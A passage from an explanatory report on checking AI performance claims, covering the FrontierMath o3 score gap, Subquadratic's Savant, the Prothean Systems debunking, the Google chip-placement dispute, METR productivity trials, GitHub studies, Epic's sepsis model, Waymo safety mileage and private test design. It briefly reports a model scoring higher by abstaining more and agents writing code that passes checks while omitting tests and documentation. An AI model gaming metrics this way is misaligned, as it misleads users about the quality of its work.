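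No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on the problems. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was genuine but would not vouch for it until Epoch AI had run its own evaluation. Epoch AI ran that evaluation in April 2025, just after OpenAI released o3 to the public, and o3 scored about 10%.

This gap is too large to be luck. A score of 25% on OpenAI's 180 problems has a standard error of 3.2 points, and a score of 10% on Epoch AI's 290 problems has one of 1.8, so the two scores are about four standard errors apart. The different sets of problems may explain some of the gap. The bigger reasons are probably that OpenAI let the model use a great deal of computing on each question to get 25%, and that it released a different version of o3, tuned for everyday products. OpenAI's December chart had shown a score close to Epoch AI's for more ordinary settings. The 25%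 was probably real, but for four months the public took it as the score of a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use.

It therefore matters who has seen private questions. Epoch AI responded to the criticism by preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Even this protection is incomplete, because Epoch AI, like ARC Prize, usually has to send its questions to the company's servers.

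### Public access

Subquadratic answered the complaint about restricted access on 2 December 2026, when it released a model, Savant, with a public API. Savant's context is 4 million tokens, a third of the 12 million the company had announced in May, so outsiders still can't test the full length. Whedon, by then chief executive, says in Dotson's *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model* (2026) that he wanted customers to get used to very long texts before the company went further.

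Outsiders can test the system at 4 million tokens cheaply. Subquadratic's *SubQ Savant* lists a price of 10 cents per million tokens of input, so a question that fills the context costs 40 cents. Repeating the 50-item test of finding one fact at that length would cost about $20. A few hundred dollars could cover harder tests that require finding and combining several facts.

Outsiders can also roughly check the scaling. According to Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026), the model starts answering after 10.28 seconds when given 1 million tokens and after 45 seconds when given 4 million. Four times the text took 4.4 times as long, whereas dense attention would take about 16 times as long if nothing else changed. Any customer can time the model themselves, though the result also depends on how busy the company's machines are. The low price is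 weaker evidence, since a start-up with investors' money can sell below cost.

The company's other scores are mixed, which makes them easier to believe. Savant scored 66.4% on the coding test DeepSWE, compared with 71.0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 52.2% on a test of financial work, compared with 64.8% for Sonnet. It scored 92.6% on a version of RULER extended to 4 million tokens, but the company lists no rival's score on that test.

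As of the first week of December, no outside group seems to have published a score for Savant. Artificial Analysis' *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (2026) covers a different Subquadratic model, which picks between options and reports its confidence. Snap came first on the firm's index for such models, one point ahead of two others. Artificial Analysis also found that Snap improved on one set of hard questions because it answered fewer of them, 22% instead of 50%, while its accuracy fell from 9% to 2%. A developer's own announcement might well have omitted this. Snap takes in only 384,000 tokens, so the result is not evidence of how a model handles texts of several million tokens.

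An API lets anyone ask the system anything, but the company can change the model behind it, and outsiders can't see how it produces an answer. There is no sign that Savant secretly uses an ordinary search program to find facts in long texts, but if it did, a retrieval test through the API could give the same results.

### Released weights and code

An outsider needs the system itself to rule that out. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and the code to run them can repeat a test years later on exactly the same system, and can use private questions without sending those questions to anyone. If Subquadratic released SubQ's weights, researchers could also compare SubQ with the open model it started from and see how much of its GPQA score came from that model. At launch, the company did not plan to release the weights.

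Weights don't reveal what was in the training data, though, so a contamination check still needs new questions.

Reading the code can settle some claims without any test. Prothean Systems, a small group seeking investors, announced that it had surpassed artificial general intelligence. Its main evidence was a perfect score on all 400 tasks of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test from ARC Prize, in 0.887 seconds. Kyle Kingsbury, a programmer known for checking database makers' claims about reliability, looked at the group's website and public code.

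The headline score was not credible before Kingsbury reached the code. ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training tasks and 120 public evaluation tasks, so it has no set of 400 to solve. The instructions for verifying the result pointed to a download that didn't exist, and the repository needed for the check was missing.

The public demonstration did run, and outsiders could read its code. Prothean had advertised a compression system with nine stages, including "Harmonic Resonance", but the demonstration made a single call to a free library based on an algorithm from 1984. A security feature that supposedly validated every operation checked for three text patterns, such as email addresses. The demonstration was also supposed to work without servers, but entering a question sent two queries to Wikipedia and ten messages to an online database.

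Another feature was supposed to find connections in meaning between two ideas. It added up the number of letters in the two words, kept the last digit and divided by ten. "Car" and "banana" (nine letters in total) therefore have a similarity of 0.9, while "car" and "automobile" (thirteen letters) have 0.3. Kingsbury could not inspect the program that supposedly solved the ARC tasks, because Prothean hadn't published it. Kingsbury thought that a language model had probably written most of the project, and that people can sincerely come to believe in such discoveries.

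### Rebuilding from a description

In June 2021 Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie published a paper in *Nature* on a system that helps lay out computer chips. A chip has large blocks, mostly memory, and millions of small logic cells, and their positions affect its speed and power use. The system places the blocks one at a time and learns from a score for the finished layout, a method known as reinforcement learning. The researchers reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers, who could need months. Google used it in designing its own AI chips.

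The main comparison covered five blocks from Google's own chips, and those designs are trade secrets, so outsiders could not run another method on the same blocks or tell whether the five were typical.

Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to rebuild Google's system. Google had released much of the code in 2022, but some parts came only in compiled form, which people can run but not easily read. The San Diego group worked out what those parts did, wrote open versions and tested the system on designs that anyone can download. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), they reported that it often did worse than a commercial tool, and worse than simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps the ones that help. Human experts also beat it on some of the larger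 designs.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng and colleagues had not pre-trained the system on other chips, although learning from earlier designs was central to the *Nature* paper. They added that the San Diego group had used far less computing power than Google, stopped training too early, and tested on older kinds of chip.

The point about pre-training is serious. But Google had not released a pre-trained model when the San Diego group did its work, and according to the notes with Google's code, training from scratch on one public design did about as well as the paper's pre-trained version. Cheng and colleagues therefore had some reason to think leaving it out was fair. The complaint about computing is harder for outsiders to judge, since few universities can match Google's resources.

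In 2023 *Nature* attached a warning to Google's 2021 paper on chip design while it looked into criticism of the work. Andrew Kahng, who had written a favourable commentary for the journal in 2021, withdrew it. In 2024 *Nature* removed the warning and published an addendum with more detail about the method, and Google released a pre-trained model. The paper has not been retracted, and Google reports using the system for several later generations of its chips. The critics have not accepted that the system beats the best existing tools.

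No outside group is publicly known to have reproduced the original comparison, and none can while the five blocks stay private. It is reasonable to believe the system is useful to Google, but whether it is better than a well-run commercial tool is not settled. Google could do a lot to settle the question by publishing a comparison on open designs, with as much pre-training and computing as it thinks necessary, against rivals set up by their own experts.

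A successful rebuild is about the best evidence there is, because it shows that the method works for people other than its developers. A failed rebuild is ambiguous, as the chip dispute shows, because the fault may lie in either the original claim or the rebuild. Outsiders cannot try to rebuild SubQ until Subquadratic explains how its attention chooses tokens.

### Results that anyone can check

Some results need neither a benchmark nor a trusted tester, because checking them is much easier than finding them. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard. He had reportedly spent years of Sundays finding those factors. The audience only had to follow the multiplication, and the proof would have been just as valid if he had guessed the factors.

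Outsiders can check a whole theorem by computer if the theorem and its proof are written in a formal language, such as that of the program Lean. A small part of Lean, the kernel, tests every step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. A proof that passes is equally valid whether it comes from a mathematician or from an AI system with a terrible record. So nobody needs to know how well an AI does on mathematics tests before accepting its computer-checked work on the Navier–Stokes problem.

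People still have to check that the formal theorem matches the one in the announcement. In Lean's natural numbers, which start at 0 and have no negatives, 0 − 1 equals 0, so the seemingly obvious statement "n − 1 is less than n" is false for n = 0. A careless translation can make a hard theorem trivial or turn it into a different one. A Lean proof can also contain a gap or an added assumption, but Lean will list the assumptions on request. Reading a one-page statement and a short list of assumptions is far less work than reading a 100-page proof.

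In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts. A proof written in ordinary mathematical prose comes with no guarantee that it is correct, so somebody who knows the field has to read it, and a single bad step on page 30 can invalidate it. If each manuscript took a specialist two working days, one person would need about six years to read them all. If 95% were correct, about 36 would be wrong, and readers wouldn't know which.

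Outsiders could estimate how often such manuscripts are right by giving specialists 60 picked at random from a large collection. If all 60 were correct, the 3/n rule would put the error rate for the whole collection below about 5%. That would be good evidence about the system that wrote them, but a mathematician who wanted to build on one particular theorem would still have to check that proof or have a machine check it.

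## Trials with users and records from real use

How useful most AI systems are depends on the people using them. A programmer may spend longer correcting an assistant's code than it would have taken to write it, and nurses may learn to ignore an alarm that is usually false. Benchmark scores don't measure these effects. They are also a poor guide to how often a system will fail in a particular hospital or city, because the test questions came from somewhere else. To find out, researchers have to run trials with users or study records of the system in real use.

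### A trial with experienced programmers

In a randomised trial, chance decides who uses a tool, or on which tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), of the AI-testing nonprofit METR, describe one in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years, and asked them to list real tasks they wanted to do on them, such as fixing a bug. The programmers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use it. They could use AI on 136 of the 246 tasks, and mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Anthropic's Claude models.

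The programmers took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI. They had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, forecasting cuts of 39% and 38%.

The programmers were fairly good at guessing which tasks would be long, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they misjudged how much AI helped. Screen recordings offer some explanation. With AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time instructing the assistant, waiting for it, checking its work and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They also knew their projects very well, so the assistant could add little to their knowledge. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, which the tools of the time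 handled badly.

Because the tasks were assigned at random, the programmers couldn't have produced this result by saving AI for the hard ones. Luck could still have played a part, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% longer to 39% longer and only just excludes no effect. The tasks with AI were also slightly harder, judging by the programmers' own forecasts. Becker and colleagues adjusted for this, and without the adjustment the slowdown would have been 34%. They warned against applying the result to newer tools, smaller projects or programmers working on unfamiliar code.

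### Programmers who won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Across more than 800 tasks, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut working time by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, since the intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

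METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without.

Leaving out a few tasks like that can hide most of the benefit. A programmer might have eight tasks that take two hours each by hand, on which AI saves 10%, and two tasks that take 20 hours each by hand but only two with AI. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. If the programmer submits only the eight short tasks, the trial will show a saving of 10%, even if a fair coin toss decides which tasks are done with AI.

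METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Some participants worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. The returning programmers seem to have gained from the newer tools, since the missing tasks should have made AI look worse, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a later pilot in which nobody had to give up AI. Participants each had eight hours of working time to make the same model-training script run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Because METR set the task, participants couldn't hold back awkward tasks.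 But the pilot compares two AI models on a single task, so it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

Asking people how much AI helps them is much cheaper than running a trial. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early that year. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. Speed and value can differ because people with AI take on tasks that are quick but not very important. METR looked closely at the seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

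METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have remembered the 2025 trial, in which the perceived and measured effects differed by about 40 percentage points. An analysis of 5,305 coding sessions from seven METR staff members was also inconclusive. METR (2026) used an AI model to estimate how long each task would have taken by hand and found time savings of 1.5 to 13 times, which the analyst regards as a rough upper limit.

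### Code written and software released

Records of ordinary work cover far more people than trials do. Demirer, an economist at MIT, told MIT Sloan that developers reported being able to do a day's work in minutes. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines what this reported speed led to, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study uses Microsoft's records to help determine when each developer started using AI tools. It compares each new user with a similarly active programmer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

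The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types; agents that work alongside the programmer; and agents that work alone on an assigned task. The table shows the combined effect of all three on a developer's output.

| Measure of output | Multiple of the output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
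| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

So coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. Demirer and colleagues blame the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to ship. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, is 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage. This is low. Suppose a stage depends equally on incoming work X and human effort H, both of which start at 1. The standard formula gives

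output = (0.5 × X^(−3) + 0.5 × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where the −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. If X rises to 2.8 and the people work no harder, output rises only to 1.24. With an unlimited supply of incoming work it would reach 1.26.

Users gained even less. Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found that more new apps appeared but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The extra apps may be poor, or people may be slow to find them.

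The study didn't assign AI tools at random, so some of the gains may have other causes. A programmer about to start a big project may sign up for an AI tool because of the project, and would have written more code that month anyway. Demirer and colleagues found no sign that adopters were already speeding up beforehand, and they ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a check. This makes a real effect on coding likely, though its exact size is less certain. Eager programmers would probably have produced more releases as well as more commits, so their eagerness can't easily explain why the gain in releases is so much smaller than the gain in commits. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use, and has little information on quality.

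*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses one software company's internal records, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, a 2.09-fold increase.

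He and colleagues estimated AI's effect by comparing the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers who weren't using it. If an adopter goes from 20 pull requests to 33 while coworkers without AI go from 20 to 25, they attribute a 25% rise to other causes and credit AI only with the rise from 25 to 33, or 1.32 times. Their main estimate is 1.46 times at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. The true effect could be anywhere from 1.46 to 2.09 times, because AI may also have helped everyone at once, for instance by reviewing code automatically.

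Even the 1.46 figure is uncertain. Two alternative methods put the average effect of taking up AI at only 14% to 18%, and the higher estimate was not statistically significant. By the end, only 36 developers were still working without AI, so He and colleagues had few people left to compare against, a problem METR also had. The company also put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects, which suit AI tools better than old ones, so gains at other firms are likely to be smaller.

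The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not meet the demand for more pull requests simply by making them smaller. Each reviewer had to handle twice as many. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is reassuring about gross errors but less so about subtle ones, because somebody has to notice a mistake before undoing it.

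### A hospital alarm at new sites

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is easier to treat early, so many American hospitals use software that scores each patient's risk. Epic, a large supplier of electronic medical records, built a widely used model of this kind. Researchers usually grade such models by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites.

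In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on about 38,000 stays in their own hospital. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.63. About 66 patients developed sepsis per 1,000 stays. At the alarm level the researchers examined, the software flagged 181 patients per 1,000 stays, of whom 22 had sepsis, and missed the other 44 cases. Doctors would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find each real case.

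Timing probably explains a good part of the gap. When Wong and colleagues also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the result rose to 0.80, well within Epic's range. A model can do well on this measure by recognising sepsis that doctors are already treating, but hospitals buy it to warn doctors beforehand.

Later tests elsewhere had no better results. The *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an overall result of 0.65, with very large differences between sites. Results from individual outside tests range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Some of this variation may come from how researchers grade the predictions. The software updates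 its prediction throughout a patient's stay, and a researcher can grade either each patient's highest score or every prediction separately. If a patient's score briefly jumps on the second day and the patient falls ill two weeks later, the first method counts this as a success, but the second may count the early jump as a false alarm.

Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports values between 0.82 and 0.92 for this version, based on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. This is a clear improvement, measured in hospitals that use the software. But most alarms were still false, and performance varied a lot between institutions.

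A sepsis model can have a high AUROC and still raise mostly false alarms, because sepsis is uncommon. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and the model catches 80% of them while raising false alarms for 15% of the rest. It raises 40 correct alarms and about 142 false ones, so about 22% of its alarms are correct. In a hospital with half as many cases per 1,000 patients, that share would fall to about 12%. The researchers therefore advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients.

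None of these studies shows whether fewer patients died. To find out, hospitals would have to switch the alarm on in some wards and not in others, preferably at random, and compare death rates.

### Miles without a death

Some failures are so rare that even a large test will probably contain none. Americans drive about 100 million miles for each road death, so a week of video without a mistake can't show that a company's driverless car is as safe as a human driver.

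Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out in 2016 how many miles it would take. They used the American death rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, a car that kills at this rate has a 5% chance of covering n miles without a death when

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

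When Kalra and Paddock published this, it seemed to put proof out of reach. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had passed 270 million miles without a human driver, up from the 220.6 million it gives for the end of March. At that rate of around 50 million miles a quarter, its cars must have reached 275 million in early July.

This doesn't complete the proof, because the calculation assumes no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Nobody blames the Waymo, but the death counts because the human death rate also includes crashes that were the other driver's fault. With one death, the company needs about 435 million miles, and with two about 578 million. If Waymo's cars are involved in half as many deaths per mile as human drivers, six deaths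 in 1.1 billion miles would be just enough to show that they are safer at all. Driving that far would take about four more years at the spring 2026 pace.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the evidence on them is already strong. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. This implies roughly 185 crashes, compared with 1,026 expected for human drivers. Chance would typically change a count of 185 by about 14, so it can't explain a gap of 841. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

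Waymo did this analysis itself, and the result depends heavily on the human crash rate it uses for comparison. That benchmark covers only surface streets. Waymo publishes its data on the same schedule as the crash reports companies must file with the federal road-safety regulator, so outsiders can check at least the number of Waymo crashes. The comparison covers Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, none of which gets much snow, so a city council in Minnesota has reason to be cautious about applying the result locally, as a hospital does with another hospital's sepsis figures. Waymo has also changed its software, so some of the 270 million miles were driven by versions no longer in use.

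### Why benchmark scores and real use disagree

Benchmarks and trials disagree most clearly about programming. In early 2025, AI models were setting records on coding benchmarks, while the programmers in METR's trial worked more slowly when they used them. Part of the reason is in the trial itself, where Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write code that did the main thing a task required. But the agents usually left out documentation, broke the project's formatting rules or omitted important tests. A benchmark that only runs the code would pass much of this work, but the project's maintainers would send it back, and a programmer would have to spend an hour fixing it.

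Benchmark designers also prefer tasks with a complete description and an answer a computer can check. Real tasks often depend on things that nobody has written down, such as why a team abandoned an earlier approach. The gap between benchmark results and real work has persisted in models newer than those of 2025. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two that lead its own index of benchmark results. This was one employer's judgment on its own kind of work, but other employers could sensibly run the same check.

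Benchmarks have the large advantage of speed. Anyone can run a new model on a shared test within hours of its release, while METR's first trial took months and tested tools that programmers had largely replaced within a year. People still quote the 19% slowdown it found as if it applied to current AI, which it almost certainly doesn't. A company assessing in December 2026 whether a new coding model will help its programmers can find plenty of recent benchmark scores but hardly any trials.

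## What practitioners and regulators ask for

A company that needs a coding assistant or a customer-service system now can't wait for a trial, so its engineers must judge systems by published scores, their own experiments and the seller's word. Since 2024, several research groups have asked people in this position how they decide. Engineers rarely choose a system on a good score alone, though a bad score can rule one out.

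### Benchmarks as a first filter

In September 2024 Amelia Hardy, Anka Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States, eight in research, eight in product work and three in policy. According to *More than Marketing*, all of them used benchmarks to compare models, but few thought they could judge from a score whether a model was good enough to use.

A research engineer called a very poor score a "hammer blow" that could end a project. Good scores had much less influence. A software developer who worked on products had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide not to, because of a benchmark. Another product employee got nervous when colleagues cited a score as evidence that something was ready to launch.

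Researchers were easier to satisfy than product staff. One team lead said that a paper whose method doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published, and researchers often counted a higher score as success. This is reasonable, because a researcher usually claims only that a new method improves on an old one, and a shared test can show that. Product staff need to know whether the system will do a particular job. An engineer gave the example of a legal test on which every model scores between 70% and 80%. The scores alone don't show whether a law firm should rely on these models or wait until they reach 95%. If lawyers get 60% on the same questions, the models are doing very well, but few benchmarks include that comparison.

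Many of the product and policy staff therefore built their own tests. One tested safety features and could not use public benchmarks because the company's own policy defined what counted as safe. A chief technology officer had people inspect the output instead of running automatic tests, because the differences that mattered were too subtle for a program to score. Everyone wanted some human review. Even the developer who worked on speech recognition, where the standard error measure fits the purpose well, thought the ideal check was to have speakers of each language spend a couple of hours trying to break the model.

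Nineteen interviews can't show how common any of these habits are. The interviewers found people through LinkedIn, X and their own contacts. Sixteen of the 19 were men, and few had given up on benchmarks altogether. People describing their own work may also make it sound more careful than it is.

Nobody asked the 19 how they treat a system with no score, but their habits suggest that they would pass over it. If engineers use benchmarks mainly to eliminate candidates, they can't screen an unscored system, and they have too many other candidates to make exceptions. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports about 650 language models on sale by December 2025, up from about 250 that January. Testing each for a week would take one person more than 12 years. An engineer who passes over an unscored system may have no opinion of its quality and may only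 be trying to cut a list of 650 to five.

### How teams test what they build

Between February and May 2025, Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed another 19 people, who built products on existing language models in fields such as health care, law and education (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). At least six looked at leaderboards when choosing a model. None ran a full public benchmark suite on the finished product, and one called such suites "bordering on useless" for that purpose.

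Twelve of the 19 practitioners began with a vibe check, an informal trial in which someone types in a few requests and judges the answers by feel. A vibe check can still be careful. The designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same request for many fictional characters, read the replies aloud, and scored each out of ten in a large spreadsheet. Fifteen practitioners worked with experts, and 17 collected feedback from users. A thumbs up or down, the simplest feedback, helped little in legal research because an answer can go wrong in several ways and the rating doesn't show which. Watching users was more informative. A researcher on voice systems for cars described engineers seeing a bug when the user was delighted that the system had done what the user wanted.

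In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied 20 teams whose AI agents were already serving real users, and 15 of them used no benchmark, public or private. Those 15 compared versions on live users, asked experts and monitored for problems. The other five had built their own test sets. Regulated fields such as health insurance often had no public data to start from, and two teams described spending months collecting and labelling examples.

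Pan and colleagues also surveyed practitioners, and 74% of those with agents in use or in a pilot relied on people to check the output. Only 31 people answered that question, so the true share could be from about 58% to 90%. About half (52%) had a second AI model grade the work. Every interviewed team that did this also had people check the answers the grader was unsure of, typically along with a random sample of the rest.

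A larger survey had similar results. LangChain, which sells tools for building and testing agents, received 1,340 responses in late 2025 for its *State of Agent Engineering*. Of the respondents, 52.4% ran tests on a fixed set of tasks before release and 29.5% did no evaluation at all. Among those with agents already in use, 22.8% did none. Evidently, many engineers who doubt a seller's unmeasured claims are running systems they haven't evaluated themselves. The share doing no evaluation may be higher in the wider field, since LangChain's audience probably tests more than most.

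*The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) reports on a survey with 1,048 responses, in which informal review was still the most common way to evaluate a system.

There is some evidence that these checks pick up things benchmarks miss. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all technical people who used AI daily. It found that 82% had tested models informally and 86% had met a model that felt very different from what its scores suggested. To try to reproduce the effect, the researchers had AI models rewrite standard coding problems as a particular kind of user might phrase them, and had other AI models choose between two answers from that user's point of view. When that user was a beginner, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 beat the company's much smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of comparisons on the original problems, 6% on neutrally rewritten ones,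 and 77% on those rewritten as a beginner might phrase them.

No real beginner took part, and GPT-5.1 was both a judge and a contestant, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The jump is harder to dismiss, because a judge's bias towards one model should have shown up on the original problems too.

Benchmarks still give some indication of what people like. In a preliminary draft, Caoui (2025) analysed a large set of comparisons in which people chose between answers from randomly paired models, and found that perceived quality was strongly associated with benchmark performance. But a benchmark may predict average user preferences fairly well and still mislead a team whose users are all beginners.

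### What engineers say and what they do

Engineers in the 2026 survey ranked quality first when picking a model, followed by the ability to act as an agent and then cost. Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026) adds that 87% used several models together, and that 26% ran more than one on the same work and compared the outputs. Notion, which helped run the survey, gives 81% instead of 87%.

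Usage data from Microsoft's cloud service Azure show less variety than the surveys do. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms there used only one model in any given month. Most of the rest put over 90% of their usage on a single model, which looks more like trying out others than relying on several. But Azure didn't sell Anthropic's models in the period covered, so a firm that used OpenAI's models there and Claude elsewhere would appear to use only OpenAI's. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which draws on monitoring data from more than 1,000 of the company's customers, reports that over 70% of organisations used three or more models. The surveys are probably right that most teams use several models, though one model may account for nearly all of a team's usage.

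The usage records fit less well with the claim that quality comes first. If engineers simply chose the highest-scoring models, usage would cluster at the top of the rankings, but Demirer and colleagues found that it doesn't. In March 2026, the most common model in Datadog's records was still GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and had since surpassed many times.

Staying with an older model is sometimes sensible, since a firm that translates product descriptions may not need the most capable one. Switching also takes work. Pan and colleagues found that teams fit their instructions and checks so closely to one model's behaviour that a newer, stronger model can break the product, and some keep the old model running alongside the new one. A new model has to be enough of an improvement to justify that work. If a model with excellent scores struggles to replace GPT-4o, a model with no scores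 will find it even harder.

### How to build a private test

A team that is seriously considering a system can test it on the team's own work, whether or not the system has published scores. For example, a company that sells kitchen appliances might use an AI assistant to answer warranty emails. A start-up offers a replacement that it says is far better, but it has no benchmark results.

The company first needs test tasks, and guides usually recommend taking them from real failures. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, as hapticpaper summarises it, advises a small but representative set of failures, and *5 Counterintuitive Lessons for Evaluating AI Agents Effectively*, by the blogger Programmer DD, suggests 20 to 50. Such a set helps a team improve its current system, but it biases a comparison with a new one. Suppose the current assistant handles 90% of emails correctly, and the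 team collects 40 that it got wrong. A replacement that is no better overall but makes unrelated mistakes would get about 36 of the 40 right, while the current assistant got none right. To compare the two fairly, the company should draw emails at random, say 200 from the past few months, and keep the known failures as a separate set.

The company next decides how to score answers, before anyone has seen one. *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* recommends pass or fail, which is easier to apply consistently than marks out of ten. The warranty staff might pass a reply if it states the customer's rights correctly and promises only what the company owes. They should also decide what result would justify switching. Atomic Object's *A Skeptic at AI Engineers’ World Fair*, an engineer's account of a 2026 conference, gives 80% agreement with human-verified answers as a typical threshold, but the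 right figure depends on how serious a mistake would be and how well the staff do the job themselves.

The graders shouldn't know which system wrote which reply. If the company uses an AI model as the grader, it has to check the model's grades against a sample that people have graded. The Atomic Object engineer also heard that models tend to favour text from their own family, so a grader from the same maker as one of the systems being compared is a poor choice.

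Then the company runs the current assistant and the new one on the same 200 emails. Many teams skip this step. Among the practitioners Pan and colleagues surveyed, only 39% compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the job, and 26% said they had no meaningful baseline. The current system should be set up as carefully as the new one, including up-to-date instructions.

Each system should answer every email several times. Three runs each produce 1,200 replies, which take 40 hours to grade at two minutes a reply, so nobody does this for 650 models. The company might count an email as handled only if all three replies pass, because a customer could receive any of them.

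Suppose that, out of 200 emails, the current assistant handles 164 (82%) and a new one handles 176 (88%). Both handle 156 of them, the new assistant alone handles 20, and the current one alone handles 8. Two equally good assistants would split those 28 emails at least this unevenly only about 4% of the time, so the new assistant is probably better by this measure.

The last step is to read the failures, which can change the decision. If the old assistant mostly fails by asking for an order number the customer has already given, it irritates some customers. If five of the new assistant's failures promise refunds the company doesn't owe, it may be the worse purchase despite its higher score. The website hamel.dev, which covers testing AI products, reports that its writers have spent 60% to 80% of development time on evaluation and studying errors. It also warns against aiming for very high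 pass rates, because the test would then be too easy to show further improvement.

Van der Maden and colleagues found that many teams get stuck at this point because they know the system failed but can't tell whether the fault lies in the instructions, the search that fetches documents, or the model. Testers can narrow this down by changing one thing at a time. If the new system misstates a warranty, the tester can paste the correct warranty into the request and ask again. A correct answer points to a fault in the search step, while another wrong answer points to the model or its instructions.

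The company should keep the emails private. One engineer in *More than Marketing* never released test data and made sure that the model providers would not keep it or train on it. The company should also set aside some emails as a held-out test set for the final decision.

### What the law asks of advertised accuracy

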